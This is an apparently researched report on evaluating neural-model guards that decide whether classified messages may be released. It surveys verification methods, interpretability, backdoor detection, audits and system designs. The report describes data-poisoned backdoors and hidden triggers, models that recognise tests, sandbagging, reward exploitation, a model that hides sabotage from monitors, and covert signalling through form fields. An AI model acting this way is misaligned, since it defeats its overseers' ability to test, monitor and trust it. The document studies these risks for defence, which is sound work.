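1. The difference x1 − x2 is smallest at 0.5 − 0.3 and largest at 0.7 − 0.1, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.6.
2. These values are all positive, so h also lies between 0.2 and 0.6.
3. Subtracting 0.1 puts y between 0.1 and 0.5.

Since y is always positive, the network blocks every input in the region. The region contains infinitely many inputs, so testing alone could not establish this.

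### Why the bounds loosen with depth

The bounds in that example are exact, but in larger networks they are usually too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network adds two hidden values:

- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, −x)

Suppose two values, a and b, each lie between 0 and 1 and are never both positive. Their sum never exceeds 1, but interval bounds put it between 0 and 2. The next layer then starts with a range twice as wide as it should be, and may widen it again. If each of Qwen 3 4B's 36 blocks doubled the range, the final range would be about 69 billion times too wide. The verifier could not then rule out a wrong answer, even if the model never gave one.

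Better verifiers use *linear bound propagation*, which expresses the limits on each value as formulas in the inputs and so preserves some of the dependence. They often combine it with *branch and bound*, which splits the region and treats each part separately. Splitting the example at x = 0 solves the problem, because one of the two values is always 0 on each side. But each hidden value that might or might not be 0 can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

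In theory, developers could design a network so that interval bounds can verify it. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses a result showing that such networks can still approximate other functions, but the construction is likely to be exponentially large.

### What verifiers can handle

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its 45 small networks each take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and score five possible turn advisories. Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks, one of which limits the score for the advisory "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

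Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 test cases, each within a 116-second limit. The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the competition's main track. The table gives that tool's results on four sets of networks.

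| Networks | Parameters in each | What each property covers | Best overall tool's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of aircraft positions and movements | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of an image | 18 proved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to all pixels of an image | 123 proved, 77 unsettled |
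| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Regions around rewordings of a sentence | 418 proved, 662 refuted |

The VGGNet16 proofs are *local*. Each one shows that certain changes to one image do not alter the network's answer, but does not cover other images. A local proof for a guard would show that if the guard blocks a certain message, it also blocks slight variations of that message. Computer memory is one limit on larger proofs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods from model training to divide the work among several processors.

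Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for one such network, which sorts small photographs into ten categories. It classified 57 per cent of the test images correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 35 per cent that the answer would stay correct if the image changed slightly. A similar loss of accuracy would be unacceptable in a guard.

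An evaluator would also have to trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 competing tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The runner-up had no such failures, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers eventually aim to require proofs that other programs can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a running model rounds its results, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold for the software in use.

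### Transformers and text

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than most networks in the competition. The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them further. Qwen 3 4B has more than 50,000 times as many parameters. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases. This result calls for caution because the designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, which left few chances to catch a false proof, and because ACT was penalised for ten results on other networks.

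The main difficulty is *attention*, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. It multiplies numbers derived from one token by numbers derived from others, and all of them can vary together. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Verifiers that treat one operation at a time also add up worst cases that cannot all occur together.

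Text is an exception when each token can change only to an alternative on a fixed list. An efficient algorithm can then find the exact worst case, but only for one *attention head*, a single unit of the attention mechanism. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 of them. Ataei's approximate bounds for those heads were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than the standard ones, but they do not combine into a proof about the model's final answer.

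The safeNLP networks are closer to a guard because they classify sentences. One recognises questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other medical queries. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, including misspellings and paraphrases written by a language model. A separate language model converted these into lists of 30 numbers. The property required the classifier to give the right answer at every point in the smallest box containing all the lists.

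The best tools refuted 61 per cent of these properties, although the researchers had trained the classifiers to resist such changes. But a counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. Even when a property is proved, a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier, while most of the difficulty is in the language model that supplies its input.

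### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* can give guarantees for much larger models because it needs only their answers. The user runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority answer. A small change to the input can change only some of these answers, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

For images, the alteration is usually random noise with a standard deviation σ. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the answer "block", and p is above one half, the majority answer stays the same for any change smaller than:

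- σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For text, the software can instead delete words at random. Suppose it keeps each word with probability k, and an attacker replaces r words. The replacements affect a copy only if at least one of them survives, so they can change the share of votes by no more than:

- 1 − (1 − k)ʳ

With k = 0.1 and three replacements, this is about 27 percentage points. If more than 77.1 per cent of copies of the original message get "block", a majority must still get "block" after any three replacements.

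The true share is unknown, so the certificate is statistical. If 830 of 1,000 random copies get "block", the user can be 99.9 per cent confident that the true share is at least about 79 per cent. That share is enough for the guarantee, but the certificate has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Reducing that chance to 1 in 182,500, the example guard's permitted miss rate, would take only about twice as many copies.

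The meaning of the guarantee is a bigger problem. In this example, the model sees only about a tenth of the words in each copy, which is a poor basis for judging whether a paragraph reveals a source. If the software kept half the words, it could not guarantee that the answer would stay the same after even one word was replaced. A sender who paraphrases a message will usually replace far more than three words.

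### Compact proofs

The guarantees so far cover changes to particular inputs, but an accrediting official would prefer a limit on the overall miss rate. *Compact proofs* give such limits, and using knowledge of how the model works makes them shorter.

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could prove each model's accuracy by running it on all of them. But the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length.

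They then studied how the models found the answer. The single attention head gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, and copied the number that received the most weight. A proof based on this mechanism can treat many inputs together. One version checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers and uses the worst of these to set a limit for the others.

| Proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Approximate number of calculations |
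|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Use the main parts of the mechanism | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use more of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify two parts of the calculation | 61.0% | 2 million |

The models stayed equally accurate while the guarantees became weaker. More accurate explanations of the mechanism gave stronger guarantees, but some parts of the models looked like random noise. A proof has to cover the worst way this noise could combine, so small errors grow from one part to the next, much as interval bounds widen. Gross and colleagues consider this compounding of errors a key obstacle. Even the 95.31 per cent guarantee allows an error rate more than 8,000 times the example guard's limit.

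Later work also links explanation to proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations of a model, since a better explanation should allow a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) extracts the part of a transformer responsible for a narrow task and uses an automatic solver to check claims about that part over a finite set of inputs.

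### The property that nobody can state

People could write down all of these properties. An engineer can define "distant and much slower" with numbers, and nobody disputes which of four numbers is the largest. To verify a guard, however, the verifier would need a region containing every message that reveals something classified. Nobody can define that region, for the same reason that nobody can write a formal specification of a guard for free text.

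*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) finds no adequate mathematical model even of tokens and changes in meaning. It also suggests that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. That would be useful, but someone would still have to specify the property for a more powerful verifier to check.

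*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes the best-known argument for pursuing proofs despite such difficulties. It argues that AI systems above some level of risk should meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems, and that developers should have to provide the evidence. Its approach combines a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

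This suggests a reply to the objection, because a specification can describe a message's effects instead of its wording. Let K be what the recipients already know and m the message. For a list of secrets and a probability limit t, the specification could be:

- for every s in Secrets, P(s | K, m) ≤ t

After reading the message, no recipient should have grounds to assign any listed secret a probability above t. Even the canteen notice about 300 fewer people could violate this condition.

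Critics of guaranteed-safe AI object that it only moves the difficulty into the model of the world. Here, P has to describe how any reader, including a foreign intelligence service, would reason from the message, and the agency does not know everything in K. If a neural model estimates P, evaluators have a second unverified model to assess. A supporter could answer that people can at least inspect and debate an explicit model of the readers, but not a neural model's weights. Explicit models do have this advantage for physical systems, whose behaviour engineers can measure and predict. For free text, the critics have the stronger argument, because checking P seems at least as hard as making the release decision.

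### Narrower properties

Developers can still state and sometimes prove narrower properties of a guard:

- **Formatting:** messages that differ only in spacing or line breaks get the same decision.
- **Listed substitutions:** replacing a word with a listed synonym never changes "block" to "release".
- **Markings:** adding the marking "Secret" to a message never changes "block" to "release".

These properties would rule out some easy ways to get a blocked message through. They do not show that the original decision was right, and a guard that released everything would satisfy all three.

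The formatting property is the easiest to prove because the proof can largely avoid the neural model. If conventional software converts every message to a standard layout before a deterministic model receives it, evaluators only need to verify the conversion. They would have to be careful about what the conversion removes, since line breaks can carry meaning in a table.

When the allowed word substitutions are listed, the software can sometimes check every case. A message in which ten words each have five possible forms has about 9.8 million versions, which one GPU could process in about five days at the speed of Thinking Machines Lab's deterministic test. With 20 such words, the same GPU would need about 127,000 years, so a verifier would have to analyze many versions at once.

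The property about markings is an example of *monotonicity*, meaning that a change in one direction never moves the answer in the other. A trained network can easily violate such a property. In VNN-COMP 2026, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties in a set based on ACAS Xu. A guard's developer could enforce the rule about markings more simply with a conventional filter that blocks every message marked "Secret" before it reaches the model.

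## Can interpretability take the place of design analysis?

Interpretability cannot yet take the place of design analysis, because it explains only some of a neural model's decisions, and those only in part. Evaluators use design analysis to learn what every part of a product does and to justify concluding that nothing else affects security. In a guard for fixed-format reports, for example, an evaluator can confirm that no code writes to the lower network without first checking every field. An evaluator who had read only 90 per cent of the code could not confirm this, because the rest might contain a trap door. Class A1's mapping from specification to code serves the same purpose. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether an explanation of a neural model is correct and how much it leaves out.

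### Probes

As a model processes a message, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which later layers use. A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for one kind of information in the activations. To build a probe that detects whether a message names a source, a developer would:

1. collect messages that name a source and similar ones that do not;
2. run the model on them and record the activations h at one layer;
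3. find weights w and a constant b that make w · h + b positive for the first group and negative for the second;
4. check the result on new messages.

If the probe works, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. A guard's model could represent the fact that a message names a source and still release the message. The developer can investigate this by removing the direction w from the activations and seeing whether the decision changes.

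A probe can detect only what its developer thought to look for, and it does not account for any particular share of the model's behaviour. It also needs labelled examples, so any disagreement between the officers who labelled them carries over into the probe.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Other methods look for information without a list of what to find. Reading a model's neurons, its basic calculating units, one at a time works poorly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of *features*. There are many more features than neurons, but only a few are active at once. Its training minimises:

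- reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. People then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature.

*Circuit tracing* connects features into an explanation of one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the calculations of a model's neurons. The method has five steps:

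1. Replace the neurons with features.
2. For the chosen prompt, add error terms that make the outputs match the original model exactly. Copy the original's attention patterns.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. Remove the least important features. This typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent.
5. Suppress or swap features in the original model to check the explanation.

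*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". An ordinary test could not have shown that the model used this intermediate step, because a memorised answer would look the same.

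Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculated how a small change in each layer's activations would affect the model's present and later words, averaged over 1,000 prompts. For a new text, the lens uses these averages to list words that the activations make more likely, even if the model never produces them. When one model read suspicious search results, the lens showed that it had internally flagged them as an attempt to plant instructions. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". An evaluator might check whether "location" appears in the list when a guard's model reads a message that describes a base without naming it.

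#### How much these methods explain

| Measure | Researchers' own figure |
|---|---|
| Prompts on which the replacement model picks the same next token, without error terms | 50%, for a small 18-layer model |
| Error in reproducing the neurons' calculations | 11.5% for the small model, 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompts for which circuit tracing gave satisfying insight | About a quarter |
| Variation in activations that the Jacobian lens's word-like representations cover | At most 10% |

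Some of these figures understate the methods. Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts on which the model was very confident, which are probably easier to match. Variation is also a poor measure of importance. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped only the word-like part of a concept, the substitute was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, against 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. But the model could still parse text and make many automatic inferences with the word-like part suppressed, so a release decision might not depend on anything the lens shows.

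The figures are optimistic in other ways. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For a guard, the unexplained share would have to be tiny. If evaluators could explain and approve the decision on 999 of every 1,000 non-releasable messages, about 180 decisions a year would still be unexplained, and the example guard's owner allows only one wrong release.

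The known failures of circuit tracing are also the ones that matter for a guard:

- It does not explain attention patterns. When a model answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traced the answer to features that mark the correct option, but not to the reason that option was correct. A guard that answers "release" or "block" might give similarly empty graphs.
- It copes badly with unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling. Nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace why the model refused. Disguised messages are the ones an evaluator would most want to trace.
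- It normally shows only active features. A wrong release may happen because a feature that should have caused a block stayed inactive, and there are millions of inactive features to search.

People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues made many labeling mistakes even for addition, where they could check every case. They also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve prompts that it completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Each feature was narrower than the obvious label suggested.

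An independent laboratory could at least repeat such work. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes an open software library for it, which its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. But each graph explains only one output, and Ameisen and colleagues found the connections that hold across all prompts mostly hard to understand.

#### Models with simpler circuits

Developers can instead train a model to be easier to explain. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small transformers in which they had forced most weights to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the matching quotation mark, they could isolate a small circuit and follow it step by step.

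Training a sparse model comes closer than the other methods to meeting the criteria's demand for minimal complexity, because the developer simplifies the product itself. However, sparser models were less capable at a given size, and the researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They explained only how the models did particular tasks. An agency might train a sparse model to recognise a narrow type of sensitive content, but nobody has shown that such a model could judge free text.

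### Hidden triggers

Inspection matters most for behaviour that tests are unlikely to reveal. For example, a *backdoor* is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a *trigger*. In a guard, the trigger could be a harmless-looking phrase that causes the model to release any message containing it. One way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the training examples, which is called *data poisoning*.

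Random tests have almost no chance of finding such a phrase. Suppose the trigger is four words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a tester runs 547,000 messages of 200 random words each. The chance that the trigger appears anywhere is roughly 1 in 90 million. Real messages are not random, but an attacker would choose a phrase that seldom occurs in them.

Poisoning may not require much access. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number stayed about the same even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so one that changes release decisions could require a different number.

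The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a programme on detecting backdoors for several years. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches:

- *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when evaluators have similar models for comparison, but the signs become too faint in large ones.
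- *Trigger inversion* works backwards from the misbehaviour to find an input that causes it. It was arguably the more successful approach but needs a lot of computation.

Methods that worked for images often failed for text. For large language models, the researchers consider traditional detection obsolete, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. They also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by learning a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these without tampering with anything. Defenders who find a backdoor cannot be sure they have removed it completely.

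Interpretability also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described two ways to plant a backdoor in a model. The first adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input, so testers who can only submit inputs cannot find one that triggers the backdoor unless they can forge the signature. The second produces a model that no one can efficiently distinguish from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe.

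This proves that no efficient inspection method can work for every model, but inspection could still work on a particular guard, because the stronger construction covers only a simple kind of network and relies on tampering with the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who chose those numbers and reran the training could prevent that attack, though not data poisoning. Controlling how a developer builds the model may therefore protect better than searching the weights later.

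### Models that detect tests

A model can also behave differently in tests even if nobody planted a backdoor. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that an input comes from a test. In a 2025 study, Needham and colleagues gave models records of tests and of real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

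This ability can distort results. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in their tests. But the model's written reasoning often contained references to being tested, and further experiments showed that such awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

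Interpretability has helped researchers detect signs that a model recognizes a test. With their lens, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's activations during safety tests. When they removed these representations, the model could show harmful tendencies that it had not shown before. An evaluator could run some of a guard's tests with such representations removed, but would miss any sign of test recognition that the lens does not detect. Testing with real archived messages would also help. A small classifier trained only on release decisions seems less likely to recognize tests than a general language model.

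### Blind audits

The best evidence about inspection comes from exercises in which one group hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. In an early exercise run by Anthropic in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover its hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed.

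Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. *Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, and three were harmless but had odd habits that might mislead an investigator. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which were sandbagging by reading answers, trying different prompts and using probes. It then had another 80 hours when it could also retrain the models.

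In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent to repeat the search many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess. The agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool.

| Audit | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data for three teams, prompts only for the fourth | 3 of 4 teams succeeded |
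| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Answers, prompts and probes | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Retraining as well | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | 35.5% of runs succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Chat, plus automatically varied text for the model to continue | 58.0% of runs succeeded |
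| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models | Average over all the tools | 22.2% of runs succeeded |

In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' exercise, the investigators classified one of five models correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. Their probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also gave false alarms, and the team had difficulty deciding when to trust them. The exercise is too small to give a reliable success rate, and its models may have been harder to catch than ones that develop sandbagging by accident.

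AuditBench is larger, but it is in some ways easier than a real evaluation. Every model had something to find, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable investigator might do better.

Sparse autoencoders gave the agent little benefit overall, and on the models most resistant to confessing, tools that used the models' internals made the agent perform slightly worse on average. The agent sometimes followed false leads, or saw relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

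One of the hidden behaviours resembles a backdoor in a guard. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped. But when the model was made to write messages as if it were the user, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. An evaluator could not use this method on a guard that relied on a classifier, because a classifier does not write text.

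*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) reports a serious problem with false alarms. The paper studies a model altered to insert security flaws into code when its input suggests that it is working alongside other AI agents. An AI auditor examined 36 outputs to decide whether the model was following a hidden rule. The auditor answered yes in all ten runs on the altered model, but also in nine of ten on a clean one. If 1 in 100 models had such a rule, a yes would raise the probability that a particular model had one only from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

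The auditor did much better when it had to name the trigger. It named the right one in nine of ten runs on the altered model and never on the clean one. Evaluators should ask an auditor for a specific trigger, which they can test, and not just for an opinion on whether a backdoor exists. But the 36 outputs included cases where the trigger was present, and someone auditing a guard would first have to produce such cases without knowing the trigger.

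### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before answering. A guard's chain of thought could look much like an officer's written justification, and evaluators could read it without special tools. After a wrong release, it might show whether the model had overlooked a detail or misread a rule.

However, the reasons a model writes may not be its real ones. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answers to test questions and looked at cases where the hints changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 per cent. A guard could similarly release a message because of the sender's rank and then give a reason based on the content.

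*Monitorability* is how well a reader can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026) describes a mid-2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers and others, that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors.

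Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Forkast, a trade news site, reports scores of 60.9 per cent for Astra and 16.1 per cent for the earlier model.

OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary text, and other tests suggested that the model breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor. Even so, the decline happened in a single change of model, so an agency that wanted to use written reasoning as evidence would have to measure monitorability again with every upgrade. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

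Later models may make this evidence even weaker. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which can repeat internal calculations without writing anything down. The experts quoted in the article were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until no readable reasoning is left.

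### Is complete understanding possible?

Researchers disagree about whether anyone will be able to explain a large model completely. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of using interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, has argued for continuing to aim at full explanations. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that the field is unlikely to produce a reliable detector of deception, and his team has turned to more limited, practical aims. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think that a system this complex may have no explanation short enough for a person to understand.

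The disagreement is largely about whether a model's behaviour follows from a manageable number of rules. The work on addition gives the pessimists some support. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers using many overlapping rules of thumb, such as "the answer is around 50" and "the answer ends in 5", rather than one procedure. Judging whether prose reveals a source probably involves far more rules. Researchers writing compact proofs also found apparent noise they could not explain, even in tiny models. However, larger sets of features have reproduced models more accurately, and the sparse models show that training can make circuits simpler.

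An agency that has to evaluate a guard today does not need to settle this debate, because neither side claims that a complete explanation of a large language model exists.

### What a partial explanation can support

A partial explanation is most useful as evidence against a guard. Suppose evaluators find a feature for a particular office's signature block, and suppressing it changes many decisions from "release" to "block". The guard therefore relies on something a sender can copy, which would be enough to reject it even if the evaluators understood little about the rest of the model.

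Explanations can also give a red team hypotheses it would otherwise lack. If a feature looks suspicious, the team can test other messages that activate it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this helped with a model that was secretly biased against AI regulation. Their agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about regulation and AI governance. With a model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder showed features about programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions and missed the cheating.

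A third use is to check whether retraining made only the intended changes, which a list of altered weights cannot show. Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, compared a model's activations before and after retraining on a narrow subject and could often identify the subject. If an agency had retrained its guard on messages about ship movements that the guard had missed, and the comparison pointed to personnel records, the agency would have good reason to stop and investigate. Even if the comparison pointed only to ships, the retraining could still have changed other decisions in ways too small or scattered for the method to show.

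## Can the system be designed so that the model need not be trusted?

Designers can keep a neural model out of the trusted computing base (TCB), but a person must then make every decision to release free text. Any model whose approval is enough to release a message is part of the TCB. As Nibaldi explains, a proof about the TCB shows that the whole system satisfies the policy only because the TCB contains every mechanism that affects security. If the guard acted on approvals from a model outside the TCB, the proof would no longer cover the whole system.

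One way to test a design is to imagine that an adversary has chosen the model's weights. If the guard could then release a message that it would otherwise have blocked, the guard's owner is relying on the model.

### A model that can only block

In a block-only design, conventional rules or a release officer must approve each message, and the model may then block it. Let A be the set of approved messages and M the set that the model passes. The guard releases only messages that are in both sets:

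- Released = A ∩ M

Nothing outside A can be in this set, whatever M contains. Even a model with random weights could only make the set smaller, so the proof requires no knowledge of the model. It does depend on the software around the model. The model must return only "pass" or "block", and the guard must send exactly the text that the officer approved, because the proof would fail if the model could edit the text.

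An adversary who chose the weights could still use blocking as a signal, because a recipient who expects a routine report every hour will notice when one is missing. The signal can carry only information available to the model, so the agency can limit it by running the model on each message separately, with no record of earlier ones.

A block-only model wrongly blocks some releasable messages, which reduces availability somewhat, and it saves little labour. No conventional rule can judge free text, so officers have to read all of it, which takes about 167 hours a day. If the model ran first, officers could skip the messages it blocked, at most 595 a day, which would save them up to about ten hours. They would spend the other 157 hours reading messages that the model passed, and they could skip those only if the model's approval were enough to release a message.

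The proof also treats A as fixed, but an officer who knows a filter will check his work may read less carefully and approve more. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants a reliable but imperfect automated monitor. These participants missed events the monitor failed to report, and they watched the instruments less well than people who had no monitor.

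Suppose a filter stops 80 per cent of the officer's mistakes. The table shows how the example guard's wrong releases depend on how careful the officer is.

| Officer's miss rate | Wrong releases a year, no filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 183 | 37 |
| 1 in 200 | 913 | 183 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,825 | 365 |

If the officer's miss rate rises fivefold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, the filter's benefit disappears. If it rises further, the agency would be safer without the filter.

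### A model that recommends and a person who releases

An agency could instead show the officer each message with the model's recommendation and let him decide whether to release it. He must decide on every message, because if he sees only the doubtful ones, the model releases the rest by itself.

The main risk is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 to about 46 per cent.

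Reading a mammogram is different from reviewing a message, but both require expert judgement about unclear material. An officer might trust the model more than the radiologists did, since he would see fewer mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly recommends releasing 20 per cent of the non-releasable messages, about the rate at which the best-prompted language models missed deliberative sentences. Then 100 of its roughly 9,500 daily recommendations to release would be wrong, or about 1 in 95.

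An officer who would wrongly approve 1 in 1,000 of these 100 messages a day on his own would release about 37 of them a year. If he accepted the model's recommendation to release one time in ten, he would release 3,650. An adversary who chose the model's weights could make it recommend release for exactly the messages he wanted out. The model is formally outside the TCB, but the officer still partly relies on it.

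The agency could have the officer record his own decision before he sees the recommendation. This should reduce the bias, but it saves no time. The agency can also measure the bias by planting known non-releasable messages among the real ones and using software to block any he approves. If he catches all the messages planted in a year, at 20 a day over 220 working days, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that his miss rate is below about 7 in 10,000.

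A model can save the officer time more safely when it recommends blocking a message than when it recommends releasing it. When it recommends blocking, it can highlight the sentence that appears to name a source, and he can check that sentence in seconds. He cannot check a recommendation to release as quickly, because it is correct only if nothing in the whole message is sensitive.

### A model that fills in a form

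A small conventional program can check the model's output if it is a form with fixed choices. The model reads a Secret message and fills in the fields. A checker confirms that every field holds a permitted value. The guard then sends the form to the lower network and keeps the message's prose on the high side. The checker needs the same short proof as the fixed-format guard described under class A1.

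Suppose a form about supply deliveries has four fields: one of 50 ports, one of 30 days, one of 20 kinds of cargo and one of 10 ranges of quantity. There are 300,000 possible forms, so each one can carry up to:

- log₂(300,000) ≈ 18.2 bits

A tampered model could use the choices as a code. The form "Port 12, day 7, fuel, range 3" would seem ordinary, but the recipient could look up its hidden meaning in a prearranged list. If the guard sent 10,000 such forms a day, they could carry about 182,000 hidden bits, or some 22,700 characters of text. That is 2.1 bits per second, about twice the rate that the Orange Book describes as acceptable in most settings.

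The checker therefore limits how much an adversary's model can leak but does not prevent leaks entirely. The agency can lower the limit by offering fewer choices or allowing fewer forms. It can also have the checker compare each field with a trusted delivery database. If the database contains the whole answer, though, conventional software could fill in the form without the model.

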